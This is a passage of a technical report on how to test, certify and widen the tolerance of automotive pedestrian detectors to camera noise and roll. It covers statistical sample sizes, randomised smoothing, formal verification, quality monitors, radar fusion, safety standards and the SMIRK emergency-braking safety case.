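| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent tests | 95% bound on the miss rate after no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | 9,100 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 990 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

A test with no failures gives no information about ρ, so the cautious choice is to count scenes. This gives 3%, a thousand times the figure from counting images. Successive video frames of one pedestrian also count as copies, and so to some extent do frames of different pedestrians that the same car filmed on the same evening. For roll, the right unit is the car's whole approach to a pedestrian, because a tilted camera may make the detector miss the same person from start to finish.

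Copies are still useful for measuring how often noise of a given strength hides a particular person, and at what σ the detector starts to miss that person. But if one scene in a hundred contains something that makes the detector fail, a set of 100 scenes has a 37% chance of including no such scene, however many copies the tester makes.

### Weighting the results by what the car will meet

A good test set contains far more dark scenes than a car normally encounters, because a set that matched ordinary traffic would have too few to measure the miss rate in the dark. To estimate the overall miss rate on the road, the tester multiplies the miss rate in each condition by that condition's share of encounters with pedestrians and adds up the results. The shares below are invented, and the miss rates come from the invented formula in the previous section, with roll set to zero.

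| Condition | σ | Share of encounters | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.01 | 80% | 1.1% |
| Lit street at night | 0.06 | 17% | 2.8% |
| Unlit road at night | 0.14 | 3% | 10.8% |
| Plain average | | | 4.9% |
| Weighted average | | | 1.6% |

The plain average describes only the test set. The weighted average estimates the share of pedestrians the car will miss in service, provided that each condition is weighted by how many pedestrians the car encounters in it. Hours of driving are the wrong basis for the weights because a car may spend an hour on an unlit road and meet nobody.

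The weighted average also hides the worst condition. This detector's average miss rate of 1.6% is well within the 3.3% budget, but it misses one person in nine on unlit roads. The noise requirement drafted at the start applies to every σ in its range, so each condition has to pass separately, however rare it is. After 100 dark scenes without a miss, the miss rate on unlit roads could still be 3%. Because unlit roads have a weight of only 3%, that would add at most a negligible 0.09 percentage points to the average. Showing that the miss rate on unlit roads is below 0.3% takes 1,000 dark scenes without a miss, the same number as by day.

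### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing turns random tests into a guarantee about every small change, including ones that an attacker designs. It was developed for classifiers. The system makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise of level σ_s to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. *RRISE* (2026) sets out the guarantee. If the classifier gives that answer with a probability p of more than one half, no change to the image with a Euclidean length below

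R = σ_s · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. The Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ_s = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58.

The guarantee works because a change to the image shifts all its noisy copies equally. If the shift is small compared with the spread of the copies, the old and new distributions largely overlap, so a large majority cannot become a minority. The formula assumes the worst case, in which all the copies that the classifier gets wrong lie in the direction of the change.

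The exact value of p is unknown, so the method uses a lower confidence bound from a finite sample. *RRISE* reports up to 100,000 noisy copies per photograph in the original work, and more than 1,500 hours of GPU time for 50,000 photographs. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same answer, the bound on p at 99.9% confidence is 0.99993, so R cannot exceed about 3.8 σ_s.

That is tiny compared with camera noise. A 1280 × 960 colour image has 3,686,400 pixel values, and random noise with σ = 0.03 has a typical Euclidean length of

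0.03 × √3,686,400 = 58

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses smoothing noise between 0.12 and 1.00, which limits R to at most 0.5 at the weakest noise and 3.8 at the strongest. A radius of 58 would require σ_s = 15, fifteen times the difference between black and white. Goli and Farnia (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing*, explain that radii stay small on large images because strong noise makes the picture unrecognisable.

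Yet detectors cope fairly well with random noise of length 58. R is so small because it has to cover the most harmful pattern of a given length. *LipSSD* (2026) attacked an ordinary SSD detector on KITTI street scenes with computed patterns of length 1, and average precision fell from 79.8% to 27.5% when the attack targeted the box positions. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical change per value was about 0.14 grey levels. In the study of YOLO detectors described earlier, YOLOv8 lost about three percentage points under random noise of 30 grey levels, which is about 200 times as strong. The detectors and datasets differ, but not nearly enough to explain the gap.

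An engineer concerned only with sensor noise can therefore use the probability p, which smoothing estimates as an intermediate step, and doesn't need R. If the detector finds a pedestrian in all of 100,000 noisy copies of an image at the σ in the requirement, the engineer can be 95% confident that it misses that person in that scene less than 0.003% of the time under that noise.

*Detection as Regression* (2020) extends smoothing to detectors. A detector returns coordinates, which can't be chosen by majority vote, so the method takes the median of each coordinate over the noisy copies. An image change of length σ_s can move that median no further than the 16th or 84th percentile of the original values. These limits define a worst possible box, and the detection is certifiably correct if even that box overlaps the true one enough. *LipSSD* notes that one smoothed detection takes 2,000 runs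 of the network. A detector that handles 100 images a second would need 20 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 333 metres. The car would have to run this slower version on the road, because the guarantee covers only the smoothed detector.

In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) leave the network unchanged and seek a statistical guarantee that objects do not disappear. They estimate the range of the network's outputs under randomly drawn disturbances. The step that discards duplicate boxes can also delete a correct one, so they then formally verify that step for every output in the range. This guarantee is much closer to the noise requirement because it covers random disturbances in an unmodified detector.

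### Covering a whole range of angles

Since roll has only one parameter, a tester can run the detector every 0.01° from −6.3° to +6.3°. Testing these 1,260 angles takes 13 seconds at 100 images a second. Between neighbouring angles, even the corners of a 1280 × 960 image move by just 0.14 pixels.

Such a sweep is a better test than a few random angles. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) compared three ways to find the camera roll that most degrades an aircraft vision system, within limits from ±2° to ±30°. A search that followed the network's gradients got stuck and did no better than random angles. GeoRobust, which repeatedly divides the whole range and concentrates on the parts where the worst case could still be, found the most failures at every limit. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) introduced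 GeoRobust and applied it to large image classifiers, including transformers. Whenever GeoRobust stops, it gives upper and lower estimates of the worst case.

A sweep tests only some angles, and a network could fail at an angle between them. Smoothing can cover the angles in between. Fischer and colleagues draw random angles instead of random pixel noise, which gives a guarantee in degrees, but they have to allow for interpolation errors separately. *TSS* (2020) instead tests closely spaced angles and bounds how much the image can change between them. *COMMIT* (2024) does something similar for systems that detect vehicles with several sensors. It computes the lowest possible IoU within each small interval and reports the minimum over all intervals.

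By a rough calculation, this would take 70 hours for each image from a car's camera. Suppose neighbouring pixel values differ by about 0.03. Turning a 1280 × 960 colour image by 0.0005° then changes it by a Euclidean length of about 0.23, which is small enough for smoothing to handle. Intervals 0.001° wide, each with a smoothed detection at its centre, would therefore cover the whole range. That makes 12,600 intervals with 2,000 runs each. The tester can do this before the car goes on sale, but the time grows in proportion to the number of images.

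### Formal verification

Formal verification calculates what a network can output for every input in a given range, without sampling. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each value in the network with a lower and an upper limit. If one pixel value lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, a unit that computes twice the first minus three times the second gives a result between −0.1 and 0.9. If the network then sets negative results to zero, the range becomes 0 to 0.9. The next layer uses these limits to calculate its own, and this repeats layer by layer until the output.

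The limits are always valid, but they become looser with each layer because the method treats values as independent even when they depend on the same pixels. Most leading tools therefore also use branch and bound, which the survey *SoK* (2020) describes. The tool first computes limits on the margin by which the correct answer outscores the others. The property holds if the lower limit is positive and fails if the upper limit is zero or negative. Otherwise, the tool picks a unit that could be either positive or negative, treats the two cases separately and computes tighter limits for each. Each split can double the work, and a large network has millions of units.

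For a detector, a proof has to convert the limits on the predicted box's edges into a lower limit on its IoU with the true box. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate the lowest possible IoU exactly. If the true box is 40 × 100 pixels and each edge of the detector's box could be up to 3 pixels off, the IoU is lowest, at 0.80, when the detector's box is 3 pixels too small on every side. If each edge could be up to 10 pixels off, the lowest IoU is 0.40, so the proof fails when the required IoU is 0.5.

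Cohen and colleagues tested a small network that finds a single runway in images of 256 × 256 pixels. They proved an IoU of at least 0.5 for 97% of the images when every pixel value could change by up to 0.0004, for 75% at 0.0006, and for 28% at 0.0008. All these changes are smaller than the error of up to 0.002 from rounding to whole grey levels. Random noise of σ = 0.03 would change a few of the millions of values in an image from a car's camera by more than 0.15.

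The table lists some of the largest networks and ranges in recent work. The first three rows give the winning tool's results from an annual contest for verification tools, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The other rows come from Durand and colleagues, who used a laptop.

| Network | Change | Share proved | Time per image |
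|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-down YOLO detector, 52 × 52 pixels | Bounded pixel noise | 66 of 72 | Limit of about 5 min on average |
| VGG16 photo classifier, 138 million parameters | One pixel up to all pixels | 18 of 18 | Limit of about 20 min on average |
| Indoor object classifier, 32 × 56 pixels | Tiny camera movements, such as 0.00025° | 93 of 100 | Limit of about 4 min on average |
| Handwritten digits | Roll of 0–5° | 61% | 50 s |
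| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Roll of 0–5° | 69% | 32 min |
| German traffic signs | Roll of 0–5° | 0% | 94 min |

An image from a car's camera has about 450 times as many pixel values as the images in the YOLO result. The property is also weaker than the noise requirement, since it holds if the detector still reports the same object in at least one box. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the same cut-down network, so this benchmark did not grow in a year. According to *LipSSD*, formal verification is not yet applicable to large detectors and datasets.

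Proving that a network tolerates rotation has become much faster. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) called the existing verifiers that do not rely on sampling "exceedingly slow". Durand and colleagues follow each pixel's value as the camera turns, enclose the resulting curve between straight lines and pass these lines to the verifier. For rotations of 5°, they cut the time to calculate the lines for a CIFAR-10 image from 910 to 99 seconds. The method normally assumes a flat scene, such as a road sign, but it also holds for pedestrians if the camera turns without changing position.

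Their results depend strongly on the angle. For handwritten digits, they proved the answer for 76% of images at up to 1° of yaw, 25% at up to 5° and none at up to 10°. Dividing the range into smaller intervals helps, as it does with smoothing. For a more realistic network, which detects whether a runway is visible, they could prove the answer for only 1% of images under rotations of 1°. The developers had not trained that network for robustness.

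The verification tools can be wrong too. In the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed failure with a valid example. Ladner and colleagues also point out that computers round numbers, so a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the network as it runs when the result is very close. An engineer who relies on a proof should confirm it with a second tool and check the property on the car's own hardware.

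### From one image to every image in the ODD

Nearly all these guarantees are local, meaning that each covers changes to only one image. A proof that the detector finds the person in one image at every roll angle up to 6.3° does not show that it will find a person in another image. The requirement covers every scene in the ODD, and nobody can write that set of scenes as a formula for a verifier.

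Exhaustive checking works where there are few possible inputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes networks that replace a decision table, so a computer can check the network's answer for every possible input and store corrections for the errors. There are far too many possible camera images to check this way. The same paper repeats a warning that theoretical bounds on a network's performance on new data are often too loose for large networks, unless developers have unreasonable amounts of training data. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) suggests using local proofs to define verified safe regions within the ODD, but for images each region would cover only very small changes to a single picture.

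Extending results from single images to the ODD therefore requires statistics, even if each result is a proof. If an engineer draws 1,000 scenes at random from the ODD and proves the roll requirement for all of them, up to 0.3% of scenes in the ODD could still violate it under the 3/n rule. Testing the same scenes at 1,260 angles would support almost the same claim, except that a failure could lie between two tested angles, which are a hundredth of a degree apart.

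Smoothing takes 70 hours to prove that the detector tolerates roll in one image, which is enough time to sweep the roll angle in 20,000 scenes. If the detector passes in all of them, its failure rate at the tested angles is below 0.015%. A guarantee for a single image leaves the failure rate across the ODD almost unknown. An engineer with limited computing time should therefore test more scenes first, then use proofs for the few in which the detector only just passes.

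## Widening the tolerance and noticing when it is exceeded

The camera and roads assumed earlier can produce noise of σ = 0.14 and 6.3° of roll, but the example detector tolerated only σ = 0.025 at that angle. When a detector fails within its required limits, developers have to train a better one or correct the image before the detector receives it. If neither is enough, the car has to recognise conditions that its detector can't handle, and slow down or stop.

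### Training on noisy images

The usual way to widen the range of noise a detector tolerates is to add noise to some of the training images and keep their labels. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, measured how many noisy images are needed, using the small pictures in CIFAR-10. A network trained only on clean pictures classified about 25% of the test pictures correctly when a fifth of their pixels were turned black or white. Accuracy on these noisy pictures rose to about 91% once 10% to 20% of the training pictures contained the same noise, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by one or two points. Training with strong Gaussian noise (σ = 0.3 or 0.5) reduced accuracy on clean pictures more than training with σ = 0.1.

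The test noise had the same type and strength as the training noise, which is the easiest case. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that training on Gaussian noise helped against every kind of noise and many kinds of blur, but made networks worse in fog and at low contrast. Such training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad shapes, and fog and low contrast mainly affect broad shapes. According to *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021), giving up fine detail also considerably lowers accuracy on clean images. Distant pedestrians consist almost entirely of fine detail. After noise training, a tester should therefore repeat the tests in fog and on small figures in clean images.

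*Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (2025) reports that detectors trained with more realistic low-light noise did better on real dark photographs. In *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026), Pais, Faccio and colleagues darkened raw images and added noise that matched the camera's sensor. A person detector performed about as well on these as on real dark images. Developers could use the same simulation for training and testing, but some of the test images should be real, because a detector might learn the simulation's flaws and still pass.

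Recent detectors tolerate far more image corruption than older ones. On Cityscapes street scenes with 15 kinds of corruption, *GIFT* (2026) reports an average precision of 43.5%, against 35.6% for Cauvis, a method from *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025). Accuracy still fell as the corruption became more severe. Cauvis beat the previous best method by 13.8 points, but it beat an ordinary Faster R-CNN built on the same large pretrained network by only 6.3. More than half of its lead therefore seems to come from the pretrained network, which may be too slow for a car. Gains also vary between detectors. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) added artificial bad-weather images to the training data, which raised average precision for pedestrians at night and in rain by 0.07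 for Faster R-CNN but did not clearly improve YOLO models.

### Cleaning the image first

The easiest correction may be to change how the software shrinks the image. On noisy images, *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* reports a score of 78% for YOLOv8 with area-based resizing and 29% with bilinear resizing. Area-based resizing averages all the original pixels that each new pixel covers, while bilinear resizing, as software commonly implements it, uses at most four. When an image shrinks to a third of its width, bilinear resizing uses only one pixel in nine, so the noise's σ stays the same instead of falling to a third, as it would with area-based resizing.

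A separate denoising network can remove noise before an image reaches the detector. *CoRE-UIR* (2026) describes a restoration network for aerial images that recovered about three quarters of the average precision a detector trained on clean images had lost to various degradations. But restoration can make detection worse on some images even when it helps on average. In *TaskGuard*, Pham (2026) restored noisy COCO images with a network called Restormer and passed them to a YOLO detector. Restoration increased the detector's error on 19.5% of the images with Gaussian noise. It also created a nonexistent car in one rainy street and led the detector to call a cow a horse in another picture.

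To avoid harmful restorations, Pham adds a second program that predicts whether restoring an image will help and keeps the original if not. This cut the share of harmful restorations from 19.5% to 11.0%, though average precision fell slightly, from 51.7% to 51.0%. Speed is a bigger obstacle. Detection alone took 27 milliseconds per image, restoration and detection together took about 667, and the extra check raised this to about 803. A car at 60 km/h travels 13 metres in those 803 milliseconds.

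Developers can also train the restorer and the detector together, so that the restorer keeps the information the detector uses. *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025) reports that its version of joint training beat other methods by 2.7 to 2.9 points on real dark photographs.

### Adapting on the road

Some systems adjust their own parameters while the car drives, using the unlabelled images they receive. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested this on systems that plan the car's path from camera images. The strongest Gaussian noise raised one system's collision rate from 1.6% to 5.1%. In a separate test, where image contrast worsened over ten images and recovered over the next ten, adaptation reduced collisions by an average of 15.5% across five systems. On clean images, it reduced them by 3.4%.

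A system that adapts to night driving may get worse by day. *AcTTA* (2026) argues that researchers should measure this loss as well as the gain, and *Continual Adaptation* (2025) measures it by testing its detector on clean images after a sequence of corruptions. *KROMA* (2026) ran detectors through the same driving conditions three times. With most existing methods, a detector's final accuracy in a condition depended on when it was exposed to that condition.

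For a safety engineer, the main problem with letting a detector change its parameters on the road is that the tests described earlier apply to one fixed set of parameters. After a month on different roads, two identical cars would have different detectors, neither of which had been tested. It is safer to collect difficult images from the fleet, retrain the detector offline and repeat the tests before each update.

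### Correcting for rotation

Training on rotated images, with well-fitted boxes like those of Kalra and colleagues, should come first because it adds no computation in the car. The training angles should extend somewhat beyond the required limit, so that the detector has training examples on both sides of it.

If that is not enough, software can estimate the roll and rotate each image to correct it. The detector then has to tolerate only the error in the estimate and any roll the software doesn't measure. Zhang and colleagues' method estimates tilt relative to the road, with an average error of 0.39°. Of the 6.3° in the earlier example, it could remove the 2.9° from the camera and the car body, but not the 3.4° from the road's slope.

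An accelerometer measures tilt relative to gravity, but it can't separate gravity from the sideways force in a bend. At 60 km/h in a bend with a radius of 200 metres, the measured tilt is wrong by 8°, more than the roll that needs correcting. The software has to subtract this force, which it can calculate from the car's speed and rate of turn. It should also reject angles that the car cannot reach.

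Pitch needs a more precise estimate, since an error of 0.1° changes the estimated distance to a pedestrian 50 metres away by 3 metres. If the misalignment is constant, averaging repeated estimates removes much of the error. If Zhang and colleagues' errors were independent, the average of 100 estimates would be off by about 0.04°. Averaging would not remove a systematic error, and it is too slow to follow the dip when a car brakes. A gyroscope can track that dip from the last good estimate. If the gyroscope drifts by 0.01° per second, the added error stays within 0.1° for ten seconds, which is longer than most braking manoeuvres.

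The car also needs to detect when its camera calibration is no longer accurate. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that compares motion-sensor data with the movement of road features in the image. A mismatch suggests that the camera has shifted.

### Monitoring image quality

A simple monitor may be able to track sensor noise. For every image, the car can read the camera's gain and temperature and look up the σ for that combination in a table of the laboratory measurements described earlier. This fails if the sensor is defective or if electrical interference adds noise, so the car also needs a monitor that examines the image itself.

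Becker and colleagues built such a monitor for their 2026 study of self-aware detection. They attached a small network to several layers of an existing detector, which it leaves unchanged. For each image, the small network returns a list of numbers that describes the damage to the image and ignores its content. To train it, they damaged two different pictures with the same sequence of blur, noise, compression or other effects, and rewarded the network for giving them similar lists. Pictures with different damage had to get different lists. The average list for clean images then serves as a reference, and the monitor's score is

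S = 1 − cos(z, μ)

where z is the list for the current image, μ is the reference, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The engineer sets an alarm threshold from the scores of clean images. The monitor added 0.67 milliseconds to a detector that takes 4.87.

The table shows results for YOLOv10 on COCO images with mixed corruptions. Lowering the threshold catches more damaged images but also flags more clean ones.

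| Severity level | Damaged images missed, when 5% of clean images cause an alarm | Clean images that cause an alarm, when the monitor catches 95% of damaged ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 57% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% |
| 3 | 21% | 39% |
| 4 | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 9% | 9% |

At 30 images a second, a 5% false alarm rate on clean images would mean 1.5 false alarms a second, so the car has to wait for several flagged images before it reacts. The monitor did much better on Gaussian noise alone, scoring the noisy image higher than the clean one in more than 99.9% of random pairs, even at level 1. The detector's own confidence scores did not exceed 78% in the mixed test, even at level 5.

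This sensitivity is partly a disadvantage, because the alarm should sound at the tolerance limit and not below it. In the image-quality set, where σ runs from about 0.03 to 0.09, the average score rose with every step, so an engineer could place a threshold in that range. But in the common corruptions, where σ runs from 0.08 to 0.38, the average score mostly fell as noise increased, so the engineer has to check that the strongest noise still triggers the alarm. The score also doesn't predict whether the detector will miss someone. Becker and colleagues did not include rotation among the kinds of damage, so roll needs its own monitor.

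*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) provides driving videos for developing such monitors. The dataset has 10 short clips from a camera inside a car in Michigan, three of them filmed at night, and 600 damaged copies covering 12 kinds of corruption at five levels each. Each clip has a Global Sensor Health Index between 0 and 1. Aher calculates this index from the type and strength of the added corruption, so it doesn't measure how well a detector works on the clip. The dataset also has no boxes marking pedestrians, so an engineer can't use it to find the index at which a detector starts missing people.

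Aher's baseline network predicted the index poorly, with a correlation of 0.34 over all clips. It did well on underexposure (0.77) but failed on sensor noise (−0.16). Becker and colleagues separated noisy images almost perfectly, but Aher's network had a different task, which was to estimate how strong the damage was. Video compression may also have removed some of the added noise.

### Subtracting the monitor's errors

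An alarm is useful only if the car has a safe response. Ferreira and colleagues note that most studies of monitors don't go beyond raising the alarm. Handing control to a driver is dangerous when there is little time to react, and emergency braking can be dangerous on a motorway. Slowing down early avoids both dangers. As calculated above, a lower speed compensates for noise but hardly for roll, so a car whose camera has tilted beyond its limit should finish or abandon the trip safely and have the camera recalibrated.

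The monitor's delay and measurement error reduce the noise at which the car may still drive normally. The example detector tolerated σ = 0.068 at 60 km/h on level images. Suppose σ rises from 0.06 to 0.14 over five seconds as the car leaves a lit street, and the monitor waits for ten images, or a third of a second. In that time σ rises by 0.005. If the monitor's reading can also be 10% too low, the car has to start slowing at a reading of

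(0.068 − 0.005) × 0.9 = 0.057

This value is below the lit street's 0.06, so the car would have to drive slightly slower on every such street. If σ rises within half a second, no threshold gives enough warning, and the car needs a map of unlit roads so it can slow down before reaching them.

Missed alarms have a larger effect. At σ = 0.14, the example detector misses 10.8% of pedestrians at 50 metres, and the budget is 3.3%. With a perfect monitor, the car could meet the budget by slowing to 42 km/h. If the monitor instead fails to flag 20% of these images, as Becker and colleagues' monitor did with mixed corruptions at levels 2 and 3, the car stays at full speed for them, and they contribute 0.2 × 10.8 = 2.2 percentage points of misses. The detector can then miss only 1.4% of pedestrians in the flagged images, so the car has to slow to 27 km/h for those.

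Even this calculation is optimistic, because it averages over all images. If the monitor fails throughout one approach, the car never slows down for that pedestrian. Engineers should therefore also measure the monitor's misses over whole approaches.

### Relying on the tracker, radar or lidar

A tracker can bridge short gaps after a first detection, but it does not help when the detector keeps missing a pedestrian. The strongest reason to loosen the camera limit is that radar and lidar emit their own radio waves or light, so they still work in the dark. *DarkDriving* (2026) lists results for two detectors trained on daytime data and tested at night. The camera-only detector had an average precision of 0.134, and the one that also used radar had 0.435. Other differences between the two detectors may explain part of the gap.

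Radar can justify a looser or a stricter limit for the camera, depending on how the car combines the two. Suppose the camera misses 3.3% of pedestrians and the radar independently misses 5%. If either can trigger braking, the car misses only 0.17%. In SMIRK, however, the car brakes only when the radar reports an object and the camera then confirms a pedestrian. With the same miss rates, that design would miss 8.1%, so the camera would need a stricter limit than it would without radar. SMIRK's design does produce fewer false alarms.

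As Mori found, though, two sensors fail together more often than independent ones would. Darkness affects only the camera, but heavy rain, a faulty power supply or a parked van in front of a child can affect several sensors at once. When the car rolls or pitches, all its sensors tilt together. If either sensor can trigger braking, the camera's permitted miss rate is

permitted miss rate = budget for the pair / share of the camera's misses that the radar also misses

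Suppose the camera and radar together are allowed to miss 0.5% of pedestrians. If the radar misses 5% of the people the camera misses, the camera can miss up to 10%, which the example detector reaches at noise of σ = 0.134. If the radar misses half of the people the camera misses, the camera can miss only 1%, which leaves the detector no tolerance for noise.

The second sensor also has limits. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that lidar detectors, too, generally became more accurate on corrupted data after training on it. A system can also come to depend too heavily on its second source. *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026) combined camera images with object positions sent by other road users. After training with only small errors in those positions, the system scored 0.80 at best but 0.37 when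 the errors were large, slightly below the 0.39 of the camera alone. Training with large errors lowered the best score to 0.64, but the score then fell only to 0.53 when the errors were large.

Before relaxing the camera's limit, an engineer should collect cases where the camera missed a pedestrian in a dark or tilted image and count how many of those pedestrians the radar found. By the 3/n rule, the radar would have to find 60 out of 60, in independent scenes, to support the assumption that it misses no more than 5% of them.

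## How the limits enter standards, regulations and a safety case

Once engineers have set and tested limits on noise and roll, they have to defend them to people outside the project, such as an independent assessor or a regulator. They do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. None of the main standards gives a maximum σ or roll angle, so car makers have to choose the figures themselves and justify them.

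### What the standards require

The same image noise can fall under different standards, depending on its cause. Borg and colleagues explain that ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the conditions. Photon noise on a dark road and roll on a banked bend therefore fall under ISO 21448, while noise from a failing sensor chip falls under ISO 26262. A camera that a workshop has refitted slightly crooked is harder to classify because nothing has broken, so engineers should check that the analysis for at least one of the standards includes it.

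Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions that could trigger a hazard, such as a dim street combined with a hot sensor, and judge whether the system's response is acceptable. If it isn't, they change the design or the requirements. They then test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. The car maker decides how much evidence is enough.

ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide from the British standards body BSI, summarises them. Every safety requirement on the learned component must trace back to a safety requirement on the system, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure. Every test needs pass and fail criteria. If the component meets its requirements for only some inputs, its developers must report this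 to the team responsible for the larger system. An engineer could trace a noise limit to the car's stopping distance or the camera's specification, but an arbitrary round number would not comply.

UL 4600, an American standard for automated vehicles, requires a safety case for the complete vehicle but sets no pass mark for the vehicle's performance. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in general. Part 1 surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods for assessing it, and Part 2 covers the formal methods in detail. An engineer can use the series to choose a method, but has to decide which range of noise levels (σ) or rotation angles to assess.

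*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, gives the most detailed template for the safety argument. It divides the work into six stages, from defining the component's role to installing it in the vehicle. The main claim is that the component meets its assigned safety requirements in a defined environment. The argument assumes that those requirements are correct, which the safety case for the whole system must prove. This is a large assumption for tolerance limits, because a detector could meet a noise limit of σ = 0.03 and have a complete AMLAS argument even if the car's camera regularly produced σ = 0.06.

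AMLAS includes example requirements, such as the crossing study's rules on finding pedestrians from 50 metres and on the size of annotated boxes. Another example, which Borg and colleagues reuse, sets an accuracy threshold of 93% and requires the detector to find pedestrians in any pose. Hawkins and colleagues offer all these examples only as clarification. They suggest basing the acceptable level of risk on the performance of an existing system, existing standards, or the views of experts and users.

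### Rules that test pedestrian braking

Regulators test whole cars, so their rules limit noise and roll only indirectly. In the US, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) requires cars and light trucks to brake automatically for pedestrians at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. In the tests, the vehicle must not touch the adult or child mannequin. In a false-alarm test with a steel plate, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) to the deceleration from the driver's own braking.

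Testers run the daylight tests at 2,000 lux or more. They run the dark tests at 0.2 lux or less, not counting the car's own headlights, once with low beams and once with high beams. The rule has no tests between these levels, so a car could pass and still perform badly at dusk or on a street lit to 10 lux.

A car whose camera was too noisy would presumably hit the mannequin in the dark, but the rule sets no noise level. The other test conditions are favourable, with clean sensors, no rain or fog, and air temperatures between 0 and 40 °C. The test hardly covers roll, because the track may slope by at most 1% and may not have dips or other undulations. A 1% slope can tilt a car sideways by no more than 0.6°, compared with 3.4° on a bend banked at 6%.

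The car must also check itself continuously for malfunctions, including blocked sensors, and warn the driver if it can no longer meet the requirements. A crooked camera might count as a malfunction, but the clause doesn't mention alignment or give an angle.

Cars have to comply from September 2029, but in November 2026 NHTSA proposed a delay to September 2031 for most manufacturers (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The proposal also adds procedures for checking that a car detects its own malfunctions, which would be an opportunity to test a misaligned camera. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a road-safety group that calls the delay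 unnecessary and dangerous. Car makers had also challenged the rule in court, and that case was still on hold in April 2026 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

Many countries apply UN Regulation No. 152 to emergency braking in cars and vans. Its original 2020 version requires vehicles travelling at 20 to 60 km/h to brake for pedestrians in at least 2,000 lux, so it does not cover dark roads, where noise is strongest. UN Regulation No. 157 covers the approval of cars that keep their lane without a driver's attention on roads closed to pedestrians, though they must still avoid someone who crosses. Neither regulation specifies a noise level σ or a roll angle for the camera. US regulators are at an earlier stage with automated driving and plan to ask for public comments on how to assess it.

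### SMIRK's safety case

Borg and colleagues applied all of AMLAS to SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system described at the beginning, and published the complete safety case. It contains 34 documents and data sets for a system that has to handle at most one pedestrian on an empty rural road in clear daylight.

All the images came from the simulator. Eight virtual people each went through 616 scenarios, which varied the person's speed, direction and distance. The car stood still, so its body never leaned in a bend or dipped under braking, and no scenario varied the camera's noise or angle. However, one data requirement calls for examples of the effects of known system failures, which would include a noisy sensor or a displaced camera.

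Three of the virtual people appeared in the training images, two in the developers' own tests, and the remaining three (a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker) only in the final verification. Engineers from a company that had not developed the detector ran the verification on 208,884 images. The table shows the results for the detector alone and with SMIRK's safety cage, which rejects detections that don't resemble the training images.

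| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.001 | 0.0021 | 0.00015 |
| Sequences of five images with more than one miss | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| Position error within 80 m | At most 50 cm | 12.8 cm at worst | – |

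The complete SMIRK system fails the requirement on sequences as written, because its result of 2.3% exceeds the limit of 1%. The test report compared the result with a limit of 3% instead, and the verification concluded that SMIRK met every requirement.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret too. They divide the number of pedestrians found by the number of all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score only 96.3%. In images with a pedestrian, the detector found 99.9% of the pedestrians and the complete system found 98.0%. The 93% limit is the threshold from the AMLAS example. Borg and colleagues say they validated it for SMIRK in a feasibility analysis and in system tests, but these don't show how well the system needs to perform in the car.

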